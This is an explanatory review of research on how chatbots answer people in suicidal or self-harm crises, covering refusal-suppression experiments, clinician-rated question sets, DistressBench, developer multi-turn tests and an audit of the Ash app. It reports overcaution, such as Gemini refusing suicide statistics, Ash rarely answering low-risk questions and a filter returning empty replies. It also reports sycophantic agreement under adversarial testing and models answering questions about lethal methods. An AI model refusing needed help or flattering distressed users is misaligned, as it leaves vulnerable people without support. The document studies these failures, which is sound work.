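The replies that replaced refusals were usually worse. On a selection of Reddit posts that included every one Llama had originally refused, suppressing the pattern cut Llama's refusals from 34.0% to 0.3% but raised its share of faulty replies from 48.2% to 71.9%. In Phi-4-mini, refusals fell from 35.3% to 18.6%, while faulty replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. Across both models and all three sets, faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. The models also mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm less often and stopped refusing most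 of the harmful requests they should refuse.

Counting faults can't show whether the people who wrote these posts would have been worse off. A refusal is short and makes few claims, so there is less to get wrong. A longer reply might include one mistaken statement about therapy and still do more good than "I can't help with that." Under the marking scheme, any fault would make a reply faulty, whether it was a minor error or agreement with someone's wish to die.

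In one experiment, the researchers gave Phi-4-mini the protocol and then partly restored its tendency to refuse. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were faulty, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from what the model said when it did respond. A developer who wants to fix over-refusal has to teach the model what to say instead, because removing refusals doesn't by itself improve the replies.

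Apart from Gemini-3.8-Flash, the models in this study are small or old, and few people confide in them. People also wrote the posts for human readers on public forums, and may have given them a fuller account than they would give a chatbot. The error rates therefore aren't reliable estimates for ChatGPT or Claude, though any model could refuse less without responding well.

### Thirty questions, from 2024 to GPT-5.2

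An earlier study showed that the same chatbot could refuse both too much and too little. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to rate 30 questions about suicide by how much risk each would suggest if a user asked it. They then put each question to each of three chatbots 100 times. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*, they ran the tests in October 2024 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and classed each of the 9,000 replies as direct or indirect.

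ChatGPT and Claude directly answered every question that clinicians rated very low risk, and neither they nor Gemini directly answered any rated very high risk. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer were not significantly different for low-, medium- or high-risk questions than for very-low-risk ones. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

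Saltz and Leibowicz describe some of the individual errors. Gemini refused to answer a question about how many Americans die by suicide each year. ChatGPT wouldn't recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, yet both ChatGPT and Claude tended to answer questions about which methods are most lethal. A single refusal rate for ChatGPT would have combined its two mistakes and might have looked reasonable.

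A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found similar problems in four studies that compared chatbots with clinical standards. The chatbots did adequately when risk was very low or very high, but poorly in between. In one of the studies, GPT-4o didn't refuse anyone, but it recommended hospital for every veteran, however acute their risk, so its advice was useless for telling who was at greater risk.

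All the models McBain and colleagues tested are now out of date. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30 questions with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, again 100 times each. They also tested Ash, an app that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors list Slingshot AI as their employer or affiliation. The table shows the share of direct answers.

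| Risk, as clinicians rated it | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% for all three | 5.3% |
| Low | 89% to 93% | 26.6% |
| Medium | 61.9% to 68.7% | 18.3% |
| High | 33.6% to 78.8% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% to 13.7% | 0.2% |

Newer models did not steadily improve. GPT-5 directly answered 33.6% of the high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 answered 78.8% and GPT-5.2 answered 56.2%. Only GPT-5.1 directly answered very-high-risk questions at more than a negligible rate, almost entirely because it answered one of them 81% of the time. The researchers used the models without a system prompt, so ChatGPT users might have got different answers.

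Ash appears the safest in this table only if direct answers are dangerous. It would almost never give a direct answer to a student who asked how many people die by suicide. In one of the medium-risk questions, someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and most clinicians would want a chatbot to answer. But an indirect reply isn't always a refusal. Ash may have asked why the person wanted to know, which would be reasonable in a mental health app.

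The paper's summary makes this problem worse by describing direct answers as "enabling or harmful content." It gives rates of at most 11.27% for Ash and up to 54.4% for the general model on suicide and self-injury prompts, but these are the average rates at which Ash and GPT-5 directly answered all 30 questions. The comparison therefore counts an accurate answer about national statistics as harmful, and Ash scores better by refusing to give one.

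### Noticing distress without acting on it

In October 2026, TIME reported research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The research was probably DistressBench, a benchmark Scale AI published that month, which reached the same conclusion.

In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. They also listed what a good reply in each conversation should do, and gave the most important items more weight. An AI model drafted these lists from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. A panel of three AI judges then checked the replies of 25 models against the lists.

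The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Replies written or revised by clinicians who could see the criteria met 98.7%. Scores varied greatly with the kind of behaviour.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
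| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer resources the person can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Most models did well on criteria a chatbot can meet by holding back, but worse on those that require it to do something. A test that checked only for refusals and dangerous content would have missed nearly all of these weaknesses. It would also have given credit to one model for returning empty replies, which it did in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which someone's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% of those in which someone was planning suicide.

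In 35.3% of the conversations where the model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, its reply left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had asked for. Even the best model did so in 15.9%. This is a serious gap, but "fail to refer" overstates it. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the deficient replies and found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of the conversations. Often it had given general advice where the clinicians wanted a specific service.

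In the sample, 18% of the final replies offered no route to help, and 5.5% of the conversations offered none at any point. If those shares hold for all the deficient conversations, the final reply offered no route to help in about 6% of the crises that models recognised, and no reply did in about 2%. In some of the longer conversations, the model had mentioned a service earlier but not in its final reply. A person who has already said why they won't call might not need to hear the number again, so part of this gap may reflect the model's good judgement or a strict marking rule, since the judges scored only the final reply.

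Rein and colleagues tested whether the models were capable of better replies. They showed each model its own reply next to one that met a criterion it had missed, and asked which was better to send. In most cases the model chose its own. But when the researchers disclosed the criterion, it could usually tell which reply met it. By weight, 85% of the missed criteria were of this kind, which suggests that better training or instructions could help with many of them. When the models explained their choices on resources, 39.4% of the explanations defended leaving the item out as right. The researchers do not judge whether it was, and a clinician might sometimes agree that it was.

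Longer replies also scored higher, since a model that writes more has more chances to meet each criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 across all the models, and a simple adjustment for length would drop the model from first place to seventh. In Scholich and colleagues' comparison, human therapists used an average of 393 words in total across all their replies. Someone in a crisis may not read 747 words, and a good opening question can easily get lost among coping strategies and helplines.

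### Single messages and longer conversations

Single-message tests are cheap to run, easy to repeat and good at exposing blunt refusals. They also let researchers change one word and see how the response changes. But they show only how a conversation starts, and Anthropic's results from December 2025 show how much they miss.

| Share of appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
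|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations that Claude had to continue midway | 36% | 73% | 70% |

Opus 4.1 was less than two percentage points behind the newer models on single messages, but 30 points behind Opus 4.5 in simulated conversations.

The third test used real conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. Claude had to take over partway through, with an older model's replies presented as its own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they seem to have said already, so this test measures how well Claude recovers from a bad start. The result doesn't mean that 30% of Opus 4.5's ordinary conversations about suicide go wrong. In all three tests, Anthropic chose the scenarios and decided what counted as appropriate.

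OpenAI's results from October 2025 are harder to compare. An updated GPT-5 scored 91% in OpenAI's automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version it replaced. OpenAI also estimated that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. Clinicians who compared replies about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That is a large improvement, but a relative figure doesn't show how many undesirable replies remained. The 95% and Anthropic's 86% come from different conversations and scoring methods, so they don't show that ChatGPT was safer than Claude.

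Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, looked at how chatbots' replies change as a person reveals more. They recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Over seven messages, each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as an earlier attempt, hopelessness or a psychiatric hospital stay. After every message, the therapist recorded whether the chatbot had acknowledged the risk, shown empathy, suggested help and invited the client to keep talking about it.

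The model was OLMo-2-32b, which the researchers chose because its developer publishes its training data and code. Nearly all of its 829 replies showed empathy, but only 14% invited the client to continue. By the seventh message, the model was about 16% as likely to make such an invitation as it had been at the start, though it became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on. It would have passed tests for refusals and for recognizing risk, even though its replies gradually gave the client less reason to respond.

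Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal", and it resembles the soft refusal that one user described to Tang and colleagues as "camouflage". But their experiment can't show what caused it. Each new message added a disclosure and made the conversation longer, and Judd and colleagues didn't compare the results with seven messages about something harmless. The model might invite people to continue less often in any long conversation. The study also covers only one model, which is not among the chatbots most people use.

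Newer tests have found a related weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, that 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. The six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers, but had trouble when the signs of risk, like our late-night writer's message, were subtle or built up slowly.

A simulated user lets researchers test many models on the same crisis without putting anyone in danger. It also lets them study rare situations, such as a person who denies being suicidal and then mentions giving away a pet. But whoever designs the simulation decides what distress looks like. In DistressBench, the user's messages were also fixed in advance, so even a good question from the chatbot could not change what the user said next. Most of its longer conversations had only three user messages,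 too few to show what happens after an hour of conversation.

Scale AI's researchers made a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which testers tried to draw out bad replies from one small Gemini model. The researchers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often excessive agreement with the user. This shows that determined users could usually draw out a violation, at least in that model. It doesn't estimate how often long conversations go wrong, because the testers were looking for failures.

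### Who decides what a good reply is

Large tests produce far more replies than clinicians can read, so most researchers use an AI judge. Goel and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, and Stamatis and colleagues used GPT-4o for their tests with set questions. An AI judge applies the same instructions to every reply and doesn't get tired. But it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and even a very large sample won't reveal it.

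Rein and colleagues checked their judges more thoroughly. For 75 conversations, three clinicians independently decided whether each criterion was met. The AI panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat better (0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't mean the panel is more expert than a clinician, because combining three votes evens out individual errors. A different panel of AI judges also ranked the 25 models in almost the same order.

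The judges agreed with clinicians about individual criteria, such as whether a reply named a crisis line. There is much less evidence that clinicians would consider a high-scoring reply good overall, since a reply can meet nine of ten criteria and still sound impersonal.

The clinicians agreed least about disclaimers and about whether a reply had recognised the crisis. Some thought a reply had to name the distress, while others accepted implicit recognition. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to mark the point in a conversation at which the replies became unsafe, their agreement was barely better than chance. The researchers rightly withdrew that part of the analysis, but this leaves no reliable way to tell when a long conversation becomes unsafe.

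More careful instructions might resolve some of these disagreements, but probably not all. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who graded mental health replies differed on principle. They each judged risk as a whole, according to their own professional outlook, and averaging their scores produced a compromise that hid those outlooks. One clinician might want our late-night writer to see a crisis number immediately, while another would ask about suicide first and bring up the number later. A model trained on their average scores could learn to list numbers and then add a half-hearted question, a reply neither clinician would choose.

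When clinicians disagree in grading a chatbot's replies, the developer could report how much they disagreed and about what. The company should fix a reply that nearly all clinicians object to. If they split evenly, the company has to choose an approach and should say which. OpenAI did publish how often its clinicians agreed, but an overall rate doesn't show which replies divided them. The same problem arises when outsiders test a product, as when OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's rating of ChatGPT for Teens.

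### Twenty thousand real conversations

Measuring how often something happens requires real conversations, because researchers decide how many crises to include in a simulation. Stamatis and colleagues took 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to research. Ash is trained to respond to risk, and a separate classifier scans users' messages and shows a banner with crisis services when it detects suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

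An AI judge read every conversation four times and flagged those that might involve suicide or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists read it and a third settled any disagreement. The psychologists found no case in which someone at risk of suicide had failed to receive crisis resources, but they found three in which someone had mentioned self-injury and received none. Those three are 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of the flagged ones, which implies that the judge flagged about 790.

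These are good results, and the method is better than testing a product only with invented messages. But the researchers acknowledge that the true failure rate could be higher. The psychologists read only what the judge had flagged, so a conversation that both the judge and the classifier missed would count as safe. Hints like our late-night writer's are the most likely to be missed by both. The psychologists read a September conversation if the judge had flagged it even once, but a December conversation only if the judge had flagged it at least three times out of four. Even if the method caught every failure, finding none in 20,000 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 6,700.

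The audit also passed any conversation in which crisis resources appeared, either in the chatbot's reply or in the banner, regardless of the quality of the reply. A bare referral, which many users disliked, was enough to pass. Ash could have changed the subject, agreed that the person was a burden or repeated a stock phrase, and the conversation would still have passed as long as the banner was on the screen.

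The evidence from Stamatis and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that published tests greatly exaggerate how often Ash fails in practice. The tests used the chatbot without its classifier, whereas real users had both. The tests also counted failures that the audit didn't look for, such as a direct answer to a risky question. A fairer comparison would apply one marking scheme to both sets of conversations. Slingshot AI also has an interest in the outcome, so it would help if independent researchers repeated the audit.

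Larger developers have far more conversations to study. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its standards in real ChatGPT traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. It used its own definitions and software, and outsiders can't check the estimate without access to the conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to publish them, but a company could let independent clinicians read a random sample from consenting users, including conversations that no system had flagged. The clinicians could record how the chatbot refused, what it said instead and whether the person replied.

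Chat logs don't record what users do after a conversation ends. When someone receives a crisis number and stops typing, a psychologist reading the transcript can't tell whether the person called it, went to sleep or gave up.
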